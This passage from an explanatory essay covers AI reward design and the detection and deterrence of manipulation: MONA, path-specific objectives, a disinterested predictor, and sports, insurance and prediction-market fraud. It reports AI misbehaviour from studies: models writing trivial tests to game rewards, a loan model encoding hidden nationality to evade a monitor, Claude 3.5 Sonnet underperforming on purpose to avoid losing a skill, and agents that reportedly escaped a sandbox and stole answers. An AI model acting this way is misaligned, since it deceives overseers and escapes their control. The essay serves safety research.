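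*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the oracle's answer is missing only in the world model the oracle uses for planning. People can then read every real answer, but the model has to predict correctly what would happen without those answers.

### Leaving one path out of the score

An agent that repairs pumps or recommends news has to affect the world to be useful. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) therefore proposes not rewarding an agent for effects it achieves through "delicate" parts of the world, while still rewarding its other effects. A part of the world is delicate if an agent could easily do harm by manipulating it and nobody can say exactly what state it should be in. A reader's political beliefs are an example.

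A path-specific objective scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part of the world had developed as it would under a default action. In the factory, the owner could treat breakdowns as the delicate part and the standard settings as the default. Suppose ten pumps a month break under those settings, and the repairer fixes 90% of broken pumps. The repairer would then be rewarded for nine repairs a month, however many pumps actually broke.

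| Repairer's settings | Breakdowns | Repairs made | Repairs credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 5.4 | 9 |
| Standard | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Valves half shut | 15 | 13.5 | 9 |

A repairer that learns to fix 95% of broken pumps gets credit for 9.5 repairs, so it still has a reason to improve. It no longer gains or loses by breaking pumps, and it gets nothing for preventing breakdowns. If leaving the valves half shut saves time and lets it fix 92% of broken pumps, it will leave them half shut for that reason, and the factory will still have 15 breakdowns. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require a delicate part of the world to be stable, meaning that an agent with no interest in it is unlikely to damage it by accident. Path-specific objectives are for things that nobody can price. The owner knows what a pump breakdown costs, so the charge per fault described earlier is a better remedy for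 pumps.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to get past. For the path-specific agent, the training calculates the reward as if the person were still standing there, so pushing achieves nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, since it may respond to the person's position as long as it does not use that position as a means to get more reward.

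Farquhar and colleagues also returned to Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where recommenders had learned to change their readers' tastes. They scored each recommender as if its readers' tastes had stayed the same or had changed only as they would have under a default rule. Tastes drifted more slowly, accuracy fell only slightly and training took less than 15% longer. But tastes still drifted, as they did to some extent even with a recommender that chose at random, so they were not stable by Farquhar and colleagues' own definition.

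To use the method, a designer has to know which part of the world is delicate, how the agent's actions affect it, and how that part would have developed under the default action. The last is the hardest to know, because the score combines the agent's repairs in one version of the month with the breakdowns from another, and a real factory can't run the same month twice. Experiments can reveal such effects over a single step, but over several steps the designer needs extra assumptions. These are safest in a simulator that can replay the same month with different settings.

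Where no good simulator exists, Farquhar and colleagues suggest using a simple rule to describe how the delicate part normally changes, or freezing it at its present value. Whatever the designer chooses must not depend on what the agent does. For example, if the owner used last month's breakdowns as the standard, the repairer could gain by breaking more pumps this month.

### Replacing later results with approval

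Some harmful strategies take several steps. The repairer leaves a valve half shut today and earns a point for fixing the pump next week, and ordinary reinforcement learning gives today's step some of the credit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the two methods train each step to maximise different sums:

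**Ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards**

**MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval now**

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose purpose the overseer can see. For example, half shutting a valve earns no approval if the overseer sees no reason for it, even if the overseer does not recognise it as sabotage.

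Researchers at Google DeepMind compared the methods in three settings. In the two that used a language model, both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the coding setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rewarded it for correct tests but did not check whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass them, for example by giving every test the same correct answer. Its training score was higher than under MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of thorough tests. The researchers had told Gemini to program badly at the start so that training had something to improve.

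The loan setting tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

The model given ordinary training satisfied the monitor but scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to pass on the nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh teacher and doubtfully for an English one. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as it could have without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

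The last setting was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the game ended when the camera detected it. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes in, but an agent trained one step at a time did not block the camera. Here the researchers calculated approval based on a well-behaved agent, and they could add errors to the calculation. With larger errors, the agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task, which brought it closer to the point where it would cheat. Even with large errors, some planning distance gave good results without cheating.

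These experiments show that the mechanism works, but only on a small scale. The language-model tasks had two steps each, whereas an agent that runs a factory might take thousands.

Another experiment shows how easily a designer could undo the protection. The researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval, instead of asking for an opinion of the rewritten application. The model soon learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its rewrites, and nationality affected the decisions again.

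MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the coding setting, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent can gain approval by flattering or misleading the overseer, as the chatbots trained on users' ratings did. The designer therefore has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge properly. Even then, Farquhar and colleagues do not guarantee that the agent won't cheat. It may take the first step of a cheat because that step happens to look good on its own, or it may have picked up a tendency to cheat from another part of its training.

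### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes a model that only makes predictions. The model's training, called consequence-invariant training, ignores every consequence of those predictions.

The developer fixes the data before training starts. The model learns to give the probabilities that follow from those data and a neutral starting assumption about how the world works. Training may not reward, penalise or rank versions of the model by what happens, or might happen, when people use their predictions. A developer who released several versions and kept the one with the best live results would break this rule, even if each version had trained on old data. The data for a new model may include later events, but only as ordinary records.

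The data also distinguish facts from claims. A pump's measured temperature is recorded as a fact, but an engineer's remark that the pump is fine is recorded only as something the engineer said. The model then has to work out whether the remark was true. Bengio and colleagues hope this will stop the model from imitating people's goals and deceptions along with their words.

The model can still predict the effects of its own forecasts. In the earlier bank-run example, a separate program would query the model about what would happen after each of the three self-fulfilling forecasts. It could then publish the 10% forecast because that one does the least harm. The program would make this choice instead of the model, and people can inspect the program's rules.

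A model could still turn out dangerous by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a model dangerous if using it, even behind a filter that blocks predictions it expects to be harmful, would raise the odds of some specified disaster by more than a set amount. They prove that

**chance that training produces a dangerous model ≤ C × R**

Untrained models with random settings can be grouped by how far their predictions are from the correct probabilities. R is the largest share of dangerous models in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share in any group. If one model in a billion is dangerous and training makes such models at most a thousand times more common, the chance that training produces a dangerous model is at most one in a million.

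The argument depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a disaster would require many errors in the same direction. In their example, a disaster requires a model to miss 100 warning signs in conversations with each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the proof does not assume independence. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since one misunderstanding in a model can cause thousands of similar errors. If a single misunderstanding caused all 10,000, the chance would be 1%.

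They expect C to be small because nothing in the training points towards dangerous models. This is plausible, but they assume a limit on C without proving it. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Finding many dangerous models in tests would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

The wider case for safety needs further assumptions. The data must contain enough evidence to recognise the danger and must not have been selected to steer the model. People must have specified the right disaster to guard against. The filter must also work over a series of predictions, because many small risks can add up to a large one. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse or disasters that a single wrong answer could cause.

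Bengio and colleagues set out the requirements the design must meet but have not built it. For example, they give no finished method for separating facts from claims. They also do not want to start from an existing language model, because it would already have learned to imitate people.

The formal test for consequence-invariance also has a gap. It requires that if two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them leaves the training unchanged. In one example, published forecasts push a number up or down. A model that passes the test cannot steer the number towards 5 from both above and below, because it would have to steer equally hard towards −5, but it could still hold the number at zero.

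The proposal covers only prediction. A factory could use such a model to check a repairer's plans, but something else would have to make the plans. The proof does not cover the safety of the combination.

### When the overseer cannot judge the plan

Many useful agents learn from results. Cursor's coding model and Meta's advertisement writer improved because their developers trained them on people's responses. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players thought was a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA could hardly have produced that move, because no overseer would have approved it.

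They reply that an overseer can judge a plan by its likely results. People can often recognise a good plan they could not have thought of, so the agent can still become better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that if the approval for a step is an accurate estimate of how well an expert would do after it, an agent that always takes the step with the highest approval does at least as well as the expert.

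An overseer can also ask for help, though this makes training somewhat less safe. The most cautious overseer approves only steps that would help the overseer carry out their own plan. A less cautious one estimates how useful a step will be to the agent, or asks a research team or a prediction market. But traders in such a market might notice the hidden nationality in a loan application and correctly predict a high score, which would lead the overseer to approve the trick. An overseer who runs the plan in a simulator will reward any trick that works there, and one who waits for the real result is using ordinary training.

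Overseers can themselves learn from results. An engineer who has found out why a new valve setting reduces breakdowns can approve it from then on. But if the engineer approves whatever raised the repairer's figures last month, without asking why, the agent's effects once again influence its reward.

When nobody can tell whether a plan is good, the designer can break it into smaller steps, or let the agent learn from results a few steps ahead and rely on approval for the rest. The second option allows better performance but also more cheating. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, except where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable, because developers could still detect most cheating and fix it before it did serious harm.

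Suppose a repairer finds 100 strategies that raise output and that no engineer can explain. Ninety are real improvements worth $10,000 each. The other ten raise output by running the pumps too hot, and each ends in a breakdown. Rejecting all 100 gives up $900,000, which is worthwhile only if each breakdown costs more than $90,000. At the factory, a breakdown costs $50,000, so the owner does better to train on output and accept the damage. In a chemical plant where an overheated pump could cause an explosion, the owner should reject all 100. But an owner who cannot tell the good strategies from the bad ones probably does not know how many are bad. If twenty were bad, rejecting all 100 would be better even at $50,000 per breakdown.

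## Detecting that an outcome was caused for the reward

An owner who pays or trains a repair agent on results needs a way to find out whether the agent caused the breakdowns it repaired. Insurers, sports bodies and exchanges face similar questions and use three kinds of evidence: unusual stakes before the event, unusual outcomes where a lot of money depends on them, and traces of the act itself.

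Three kinds of evidence can suggest that an owner burned down a house for the insurance money. The owner may have had an unusual stake in the fire, such as insurance that was doubled a month earlier. The insurer may know of a pattern in outcomes, such as over-insured houses burning more often than others, although this cannot show who set fire to any particular house. There may also be a trace of the act, such as petrol on the floorboards.

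### How insurers choose which claims to investigate

Insurers cannot investigate every claim, so they screen them first. A claims handler or a computer program checks each claim for warning signs, such as a very new policy, a loss without witnesses, missing receipts or an owner in debt. If a claim has few signs, the insurer usually pays it without further checks. Doubtful claims go to a special investigation unit, which may interview the claimant, inspect the scene, and compare the claim with phone, bank and repair records. Insurers use the warning signs only to decide where to look, not as proof of fraud, since many honest people are in debt.

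Dionne and Gagné (2002), in *Replacement Cost Endorsement and Opportunistic Fraud in Automobile Insurance*, measured how a financial stake affected reported car thefts in Quebec. Some drivers had extra cover that paid for a brand-new car if theirs was stolen, usually for the first two years. By the end of that period the car had lost much of its value, so the owner gained from a theft. These drivers were more likely to report a theft near the end of the extra cover. Thieves have no reason to care when a policy runs out, so some owners had probably arranged or invented the theft, though the pattern could not identify which ones.

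### Sumo wrestlers who need one more win

The best-known study of this kind, *Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002), examines Japanese sumo. Each wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament. An extra win usually moves him up about three places in the rankings, but the eighth win, which gives him a winning record, moves him up about eleven. The study estimates that one place is worth roughly $3,000 a year. A wrestler with seven wins and seven losses therefore has much more to gain from his last bout than an opponent with eight wins has to lose, so both could profit from a deal.

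Duggan and Levitt examined more than 32,000 bouts between 1989 and 2000. They found that 12.2% of wrestlers finished with seven wins and 26.0% with eight, whereas 19.6% would finish with each total if every bout were an even contest. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win got it about 25 percentage points more often than expected. If honest bouts are even and the wrestler who needs the win always gets it in a rigged bout, about half of those last-day bouts must have been rigged.

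Because the wrestlers might have tried harder when more was at stake, Duggan and Levitt looked for patterns that effort could not explain. When the same two men next met, the one who had won the crucial bout lost about 10 percentage points more often than usual, as if he were repaying a favour. Wrestlers who had lost the crucial bout showed no such drop. The extra wins in crucial bouts disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was reporting allegations of cheating, and when the opponent was in the running for a prize and so had his own reason to win.

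Two former wrestlers had also publicly named 29 men as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the supposedly corrupt men met, the one who needed the win won 26 percentage points more often than usual. Bouts involving a supposedly honest man showed no significant effect. Wrestlers who had not been named behaved much like those named as corrupt.

This is strong evidence that many bouts were rigged, but it does not prove that any particular bout was. Direct evidence came later, in 2011, when Japanese police investigating illegal bets on baseball found text messages in which wrestlers had arranged results. The sumo association then cancelled its next tournament.

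### Basketball teams that win by too little

A similar study of American college basketball has held up much less well. Bookmakers set a point spread for each game, and a bet on the favourite wins only if the team wins by more than the spread. In point shaving, a player takes a bribe to keep the winning margin below the spread, for example by missing a few shots so that a team favoured by 12 points wins by only eight.

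The economist Justin Wolfers studied 44,120 games played between 1989 and 2005. According to Sports Illustrated's *Shaving Lather* (2006), favourites overall beat the spread 50.01% of the time, but teams favoured by 12 or more points did so only 48.37% of the time and narrowly missed it unusually often. Wolfers estimated that players had shaved points in about 6% of the games with a strong favourite, or roughly 500 in total.

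That estimate assumed that honest results would fall evenly on either side of the spread. Gregory (2017), in *Do Basketball Scoring Patterns Reflect Illegal Point Shaving or Optimal In-Game Adjustments?*, tested the assumption with a model of teams that care only about winning. Late in a game, the leading team holds the ball to use up time and the trailing team hurries its shots. Holding the ball hurts a team less than hurrying does, so the leader changes its play more, and big leads tend to shrink or grow more slowly. Gregory fitted the model to the first halves of real games, simulated the second halves, and applied Wolfers's test to the results. The test indicated about as much point shaving in these simulated games, which had none, as Wolfers had found in the real ones.

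Other researchers reached the same conclusion from different evidence. Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, found similar patterns in games where bookmakers had offered no spread, so hardly anyone could have profited from fixing them. The review *A case study in sports law analytics* describes a study by Borghesi and Dare in which strong favourites allowed their opponents fewer points than expected. A player at the centre of a real scandal in 1994 had told investigators that he shaved points mainly by defending badly, which would have let opponents score more. The review concludes that most later studies refute the claim of widespread cheating.

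Duggan and Levitt's conclusion is more convincing because they tested several consequences of cheating that honest effort would not produce. Wolfers, who called the basketball result only prima facie evidence, relied mostly on one pattern that ordinary tactics also turned out to produce. The factory owner could make the same mistake. If repairing old pumps pays more than repairing new ones, the pumps with the higher fee may break down more often only because they are old.

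### When most flags are wrong

When cheating is rare, most of the games flagged by even a good test can be honest. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 games are fixed, and that a test catches 90% of the fixed games and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It then flags 90 fixed games and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. Such a test, with the same error rates and applied only to the flagged games, would still flag 81 of the fixed games and about 25 of the honest ones, so 77% of the remaining flags would be right. In basketball, the players' bank records would be a better second test than another measure of the winning margin, because the same late-game tactics could mislead both margin tests.

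The investigator could also make the first test stricter. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest games, it would raise about ten false alarms. If it also caught only 30 of the 100 fixed games, three-quarters of its flags would be correct, but it would miss the other 70 fixed games.

Organisations that monitor sports betting have little choice but to be strict about which matches they flag. The International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA), which represents regulated bookmakers, watches more than 1.5 million matches a year. If it wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would raise about 75,000 false alarms. IBIA raised 300 alerts in 2025, up from 232 the year before, according to its *Football and tennis continue to dominate suspicious betting activity* (2026). Its *Integrity Report* (2026) lists 70 for the first quarter of 2026, and IBIA reported 76 for the second.

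### What betting alerts lead to

Monitors look mainly at the bets. The data company Sportradar follows odds at more than 600 bookmakers and the activity of individual accounts at hundreds of betting operators. Its software flags unusual patterns, and analysts review every alert before anyone acts on it. Sportradar's *Integrity in Action 2025* (2026) describes a football match in which the odds on the result stayed steady, but several accounts that rarely bet on corner kicks placed similar, unusually large bets on them within a short time. The analysts judged the betting suspicious, and Sportradar thinks they might have missed it without the software.

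Sportradar found 1,116 suspicious matches in 2025, or one in every 709. The International Tennis Integrity Agency received 68 match alerts that year, down from 95 in 2024, according to its *Annual Review 2025*. The table lists these figures alongside the sanctions each organisation reported for 2025.

| Organisation | Suspicious matches or alerts, 2025 | Sanctions announced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
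| Sportradar | 1,116 matches | 125 sanctions |
| IBIA | 300 alerts | 54 matches proven corrupt; 24 players, teams and officials sanctioned |
| ITIA | 68 alerts | 47 people sanctioned under its anti-corruption rules |

Cases can take years and one match can lead to several sanctions, so dividing one column by the other does not give the share of alerts that led to sanctions. IBIA's 54 proven matches equal 18% of its alerts for the year, but that figure is only a rough guide. The remaining alerts were not necessarily mistakes, since some matches may have been fixed without anyone being able to prove it.

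Unusual betting can have innocent causes, and ITIA lists badly set odds, well-informed bettors, and a player's fitness, fatigue or form. In 2025, it proved more cases where the conduct had triggered no alert than cases where it had. It also gathers reports from players and information from the police, and it has opened a confidential messaging service where players can report corrupt approaches. A factory owner who relied only on automatic alarms would probably also miss a lot of sabotage.

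### One rigged pitch and a series of them

Macey and Enriques point out that a single rigged pitch looks like any other miss. A series can look different, though, if investigators know which pitches people bet on.

Suppose a pitcher normally misses 40% of the time, throws 2,000 pitches and deliberately misses with 18, the number prosecutors attributed to Emmanuel Clase. His share of misses rises to about 40.5%, which nobody would notice. But if betting records show unusually large bets on a miss for exactly those 18 pitches, the chance that an honest pitcher would have missed with all of them is 0.4^18, or about one in 15 million.

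The investigator has to choose pitches by the bets placed on them, not by their results, because selecting only the pitches that missed would produce an unbroken run of misses for any pitcher. The 40% also has to be right for the situations in which people bet. If a pitcher usually aims outside the strike zone at certain moments, a well-informed bettor could win often without the pitcher's help.

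Short series are much weaker evidence, especially when investigators search widely. An honest pitcher has about a 1% chance of missing on all five of five suspicious bets, so a search through 1,000 honest pitchers with five such bets each would turn up about ten who missed on all five.

### Suspicious trades on Polymarket

Polymarket's trades are public, so researchers can easily see unusual stakes. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. One account had started buying contracts on an American strike 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance, and made about $553,000. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes several cases, including this one.

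Mitts and Ofir then searched more than 93,000 Polymarket markets over two years. They scored each trader's wallet separately in each market, because an insider may know about only one event. The score was based on five signals: how large the bet was compared with other people's bets, how large it was for that trader, how profitable it was, how soon before the event it came, and how one-sided the trader's betting was.

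The search flagged 210,718 combinations. Traders made money in 69.9% of them, far more often than chance would explain, and earned about $143 million in total. These figures are weaker evidence of wrongdoing than they seem. Profit was one of the five signals, so the search was bound to favour winners. Many of the traders had also bought contracts that were already likely to pay. Macey and Enriques report that Mitts and Ofir later compared the results with the prices traders had paid. The prices implied that 74.35% of the flagged positions would win, and 75.03% did.

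The evidence is stronger for the most suspicious trades. Combinations in the two highest score groups earned $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while those in the two lower groups earned $52.8 million less. Mitts and Ofir first described the $143 million as almost certainly a lower bound on abnormal profits, but the later version of their paper no longer presents it as a lower bound on insider-trading profits.

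They also warn that trading data alone cannot prove a breach of duty. A trader who profited may have misused a secret, analysed public information well or been lucky. A profitable trade may have been one half of a larger position that lost money elsewhere. The public record also doesn't show who owns a wallet or where its owner got the information.

Other searches give quite different impressions of how common the problem is. A study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, which Macey and Enriques cite, used stricter criteria and identified 967 likely insiders among about 1.72 million accounts, who made 0.2% of trades by volume and 1.3% of profits. The method probably misses people who trade on a secret only once, because it looks for implausibly good track records. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that long-shot bets in military markets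 won 52% of the time. That is remarkable for long shots, but one surprise attack can make hundreds of these bets win together, so the wins are not independent evidence.

These data also may not distinguish a trader who knows that an event is coming from one who intends to cause it, because both may place the same bets. The person who bought contracts on the Iran strike may well have known about it, but nothing in the trades suggests that they brought it about. The late bursts of Bitcoin buying that moved the settlement price are better evidence of interference, because a trader who only foresaw the outcome had no need to move the price.

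An exchange that knows its customers' names can connect a trader to an event more directly. *Prediction Market Surveillance* (Swope and Davidson) describes the first two cases that the exchange Kalshi brought over event contracts, in February 2026. One involved a political candidate who traded on his own candidacy, and the other a video editor who traded on what would appear in videos from the channel he worked for. Because Kalshi knew who they were, it did not need a long record of suspicious wins.

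### Testing an agent with and without a stake

With an AI agent, unlike with a pitcher, investigators can keep a complete record of its commands, return it to the same situation thousands of times, and change only the reward.

In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave language models arithmetic problems along with documents about what would happen after the test. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when the documents gave it a reason to do well. It got 34% right when it read that a score above 50% would lead its developers to remove its skill at arithmetic. Ordinary mistakes could not explain the difference between the two scores, although any one wrong answer could have passed for such a mistake.

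Some of the experiments described earlier, such as Højmark and colleagues' work with o3, also varied what was at stake. Such a test needs a check that it could have detected an effect, such as Zhou and Ackerman's plain instruction to try hard. Without that check, finding no difference may only mean that the test was too weak.

The factory owner could run a similar test on real pumps. Each month, the owner randomly chooses 50 of the 100 pumps, pays the repair fee only for those, and tells the agent and its operator which ones they are. Random selection ensures that the chosen pumps are not older or more heavily used on average. The agent and operator must be told because an agent that doesn't know which repairs earn the fee has no reason to treat the pumps differently.

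If the agent repairs the paid pumps faster, the fee is working as intended, but if those pumps also break more often, the agent may be causing breakdowns to earn the fee. Suppose that 5% of pumps normally fail each month, and the agent sabotages two of the paid ones, raising each one's chance of failure to 65%. The owner should then expect about 3.7 breakdowns a month among the paid pumps and 2.5 among the rest. Both numbers vary widely by chance, so it would take about 28 months to detect the difference reliably. Testing the agent in a simulated factory would be much quicker, though the agent might recognise the simulation and behave better there.

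This test can fail completely if the agent cheats out of habit. A repair agent that learned in training to leave valves half shut may do so whether or not it is rewarded for repairing a pump. To find such a habit, the developer has to vary the reward during training. For example, the developer could reward one copy for completed repairs and another for the hours that pumps run, then compare how often each copy's pumps break.

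Comparing many behaviours raises the problem of false alarms again. If a developer compares 200 behaviours and flags every difference large enough to arise by chance only 5% of the time, they will flag about ten harmless ones. They can rule out most of these with little effort by repeating the test on fresh runs, whereas someone investigating a single football match cannot rerun it.

Complete records help the owner trace a pattern to a particular act. If the paid pumps break more often, the owner can look up which commands came before the breakdowns, using logs that the agent cannot edit. The logs may show that the agent half shut a valve but not why it did so. The agent's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to the reason, as Williams and colleagues showed with therapy chatbots.

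### What is harder to see with AI agents

Sports investigators often start with a strange bet, but an AI agent usually doesn't place one. If the factory pays the same fee for every repair all year, the agent's stake never changes, so it doesn't look unusual before a breakdown. The owner has to vary the stake, as in the lottery, or look for places where the reward jumps. With a bonus for 99% uptime, for example, the owner could check whether suspiciously many months end just above 99% and suspiciously few just below, as with the wrestlers' eight and seven wins.

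Outcomes caused for the reward are also harder to detect when the agents are copies of one model, because they may all behave the same way. Duggan and Levitt could compare wrestlers whom informants called corrupt with wrestlers they called honest. If every repair agent in the industry is a copy of the same model and leaves valves half shut, the resulting breakdown rate will look normal. The owner needs a comparison from outside the group, such as pumps that people maintain, an older model, or records from before the agents arrived.

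An honest mistake can also look like a conspiracy when many copies of an agent make it. Coincidence would be a poor explanation if 1,000 separate contractors damaged the same kind of valve in the same week. But 1,000 copies of one agent could all do so because of a single misunderstanding, so their 1,000 cases may provide little more statistical evidence than one.

Harm to a small group can disappear in an average. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, and it gives harmful advice in half of their conversations but never to other users. The overall rate is 1%, so an auditor who reads 100 random conversations has about a 37% chance of seeing no harmful advice. Ordinary safety tests missed Williams and colleagues' targeted chatbots in much the same way.

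The auditor would do better to look where the chatbot had most to gain. For example, the auditor can write pairs of test conversations that differ only in whether the user seems likely to reward bad advice. The reward rule is the same in both, but the chatbot has more to gain from giving bad advice in one than in the other. If, across 500 such pairs, the chatbot gives harmful advice mostly to the users who would reward it, the auditor has found the behaviour without waiting for a real person to be harmed.

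## Penalties, and whether they deter an AI agent

In the inequality Δp × W > c + q × F, F is what a person loses once an investigator has shown that they caused an outcome to get the reward. Insurers, sports leagues and regulators can raise F by cancelling the reward, adding a fine, or taking away something else the person values.

### What each sanction takes away

Cancelling the reward is the mildest sanction. A court can declare an insurance policy void, as one did with the $10 million policy on Irene Sloat's life. In most countries, a killer cannot inherit from the victim or collect on the victim's life insurance, but an innocent relative usually still can.

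Forfeiture is a weak deterrent on its own. Suppose a fraud brings in $10,000 and the only penalty is giving the money back. Even if investigators catch nine offenders in ten, the average offender gains $1,000. Forfeiture deters only when detection is nearly certain or when people are averse to the act itself, as almost everybody is to murder.

Life insurers usually refuse to pay if the insured person dies by suicide in the first year or two of the policy. Nobody can punish someone who has died, so the rule can deter only people who expect their family to lose the payout. The exclusion also lapses on a known date, which would weaken any sanction because people can time their actions around it, as the Quebec drivers apparently did when they reported thefts shortly before their extra cover ran out.

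A fine takes more than the offender gained, and a ban takes future earnings. Major League Baseball permanently bans players who bet on their own games. That could cost a young star tens of millions of dollars, but it costs a player in his last season very little. Prison also deters people who have no money to lose. Macey and Enriques report that American prosecutors brought their first criminal case over insider trading in a prediction market in April 2026, against an Army master sergeant.

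A large penalty F does not always deter. According to prosecutors, Emmanuel Clase risked his career and his liberty by rigging single pitches for a share of the bets on them. If he did, he may have thought that nobody would notice, or he may never have weighed the penalty against the gain.

### Traders who bet on themselves

In February 2026 the exchange Kalshi let people bet on whether George Santos, a former congressman, would attend the president's State of the Union address. The law firm Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) describes how Santos bought "yes" contracts, asked on social media which suit he should wear, and sold at a profit when the price rose. He later posted a video insisting he would attend, and about 40 minutes afterwards began buying "no" contracts. On the night of the speech he posted that he was watching it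 from an airport, and sold those contracts at a profit too.

This became the CFTC's first manipulation case in a prediction market. Insider-trading law did not fit because Santos had traded on his own plans rather than someone else's confidential information. He settled by giving up $17,569.98 and paying a $17,500 penalty, according to NOTUS's *George Santos Settles Kalshi Insider Trading Case With the CFTC*.

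If G is the gain an offender gives up and P is the penalty on top, the money alone deters only when

**q > G / (G + P)**

This means the chance of detection had to exceed about 50% to deter Santos. The calculation assumes that the sum he gave up was his whole gain and that the scheme was sure to work. If the chance of detection were 10%, the penalty would have to be nine times the gain, or about $158,000.

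Kyle Langford, a candidate for governor of California, bet about $200 on his own candidacy in 2025 and posted about it on social media, according to Axios' *Kalshi suspends users for violating its prohibition on trading of non-public information* (2026). The law firm Willkie's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026) says Kalshi made him give up $246.36 and pay a $2,000 penalty. A chance of detection above about 11% would have been enough to deter him. The table also includes the video editor Kalshi disciplined at the same time and the penalty it later imposed on Santos.

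| Trader | Gain given up | Penalty | Chance of detection needed | Trading ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santos, CFTC settlement | $17,569.98 | $17,500 | 50% | 3 years on all registered exchanges |
| Santos, if he also pays Kalshi's penalty | $17,569.98 | $88,856 | 17% | Life on Kalshi, as well as the CFTC's ban |
| Langford | $246.36 | $2,000 | 11% | 5 years on Kalshi |
| Video editor | $5,397.58 | $15,000 | 26% | 2 years on Kalshi |

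Kalshi announced its $71,356 penalty against Santos and its first lifetime ban a month after he settled (Neumeister, 2026, *‘I bet on myself. Literally’*). Santos can appeal both, according to NOTUS's *Kalshi Hands George Santos Its First Lifetime Ban*. Four other traders in cases announced that day received only temporary bans because they had cooperated.

The percentages don't include the bans, which cost a trader whatever he would have earned without them. A professional trader might mind a five-year ban more than any of these fines, but a candidate whose only trading advantage was control over his own campaign loses almost nothing from a ban.

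The penalties also do not rise in proportion to the gains. Fortune (2026) reports that a White House teleprompter operator made $107,500 by betting on words in the president's speeches. He had to repay all of it, plus a penalty that the CFTC had reduced to $65,000. These payments alone would deter only someone who expected at least a 62% chance of being caught, although the operator also no longer has his White House job.

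### Whom to punish for what an AI agent did

An AI agent has no savings for a court to seize, and a court cannot imprison it. The law therefore has to penalize a person or company that can change what the agent does.

Sometimes it is obvious which company to hold liable. According to soniafpearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, in July 2026 OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped from their restricted environment, broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face and stole the answers. OpenAI had both built and operated the agents, so Hugging Face would have known whom to sue. More often, liability is less clear because one company develops the model, another operates it and a third is the customer. Somebody may also have trained the model further, or a chain of agents may have passed the task along.

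A penalty does most good if it falls on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. This is the model's developer if the repairer in the factory learned in training to leave valves half shut, and the operator if the operator gave the repairer access to settings it did not need. The factory usually has a contract only with the operator, but it can charge the operator for both faults and let the operator recover the charge for the training fault from the developer.

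Another difficulty is that laws against fraud and manipulation generally require some proof of intent, and an AI agent's operator may not have intended either. Kalshi's rule avoids this problem by forbidding anyone with any influence over an outcome from trading on it, whether or not they use that influence. A factory's contract could similarly charge the operator for every breakdown its agent caused, regardless of intent.

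### When the offender cannot pay

Suppose the repairer's operator is a company with $1,000 in the bank. In the earlier example, sabotage gained the operator $280 a pump after costs, with a 10% chance of detection, so only a loss above $2,800 would deter it. This company cannot lose more than $1,000, so its expected loss is at most $100, and sabotage would remain profitable even if the fine were raised to $1 million.

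Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which soniafpearson traces to work by Shavell. A bond solves part of it. The operator deposits money with a third party before the work starts and loses it if its agent causes a breakdown.

The bond has to cover everything the agent could gain before anyone checks. Suppose the repairer sabotages 20 pumps between inspections, and the next inspection has a 10% chance of exposing all of them. The operator gains $280 on each pump, or $5,600 in total, so it must stand to lose more than $56,000 if caught.

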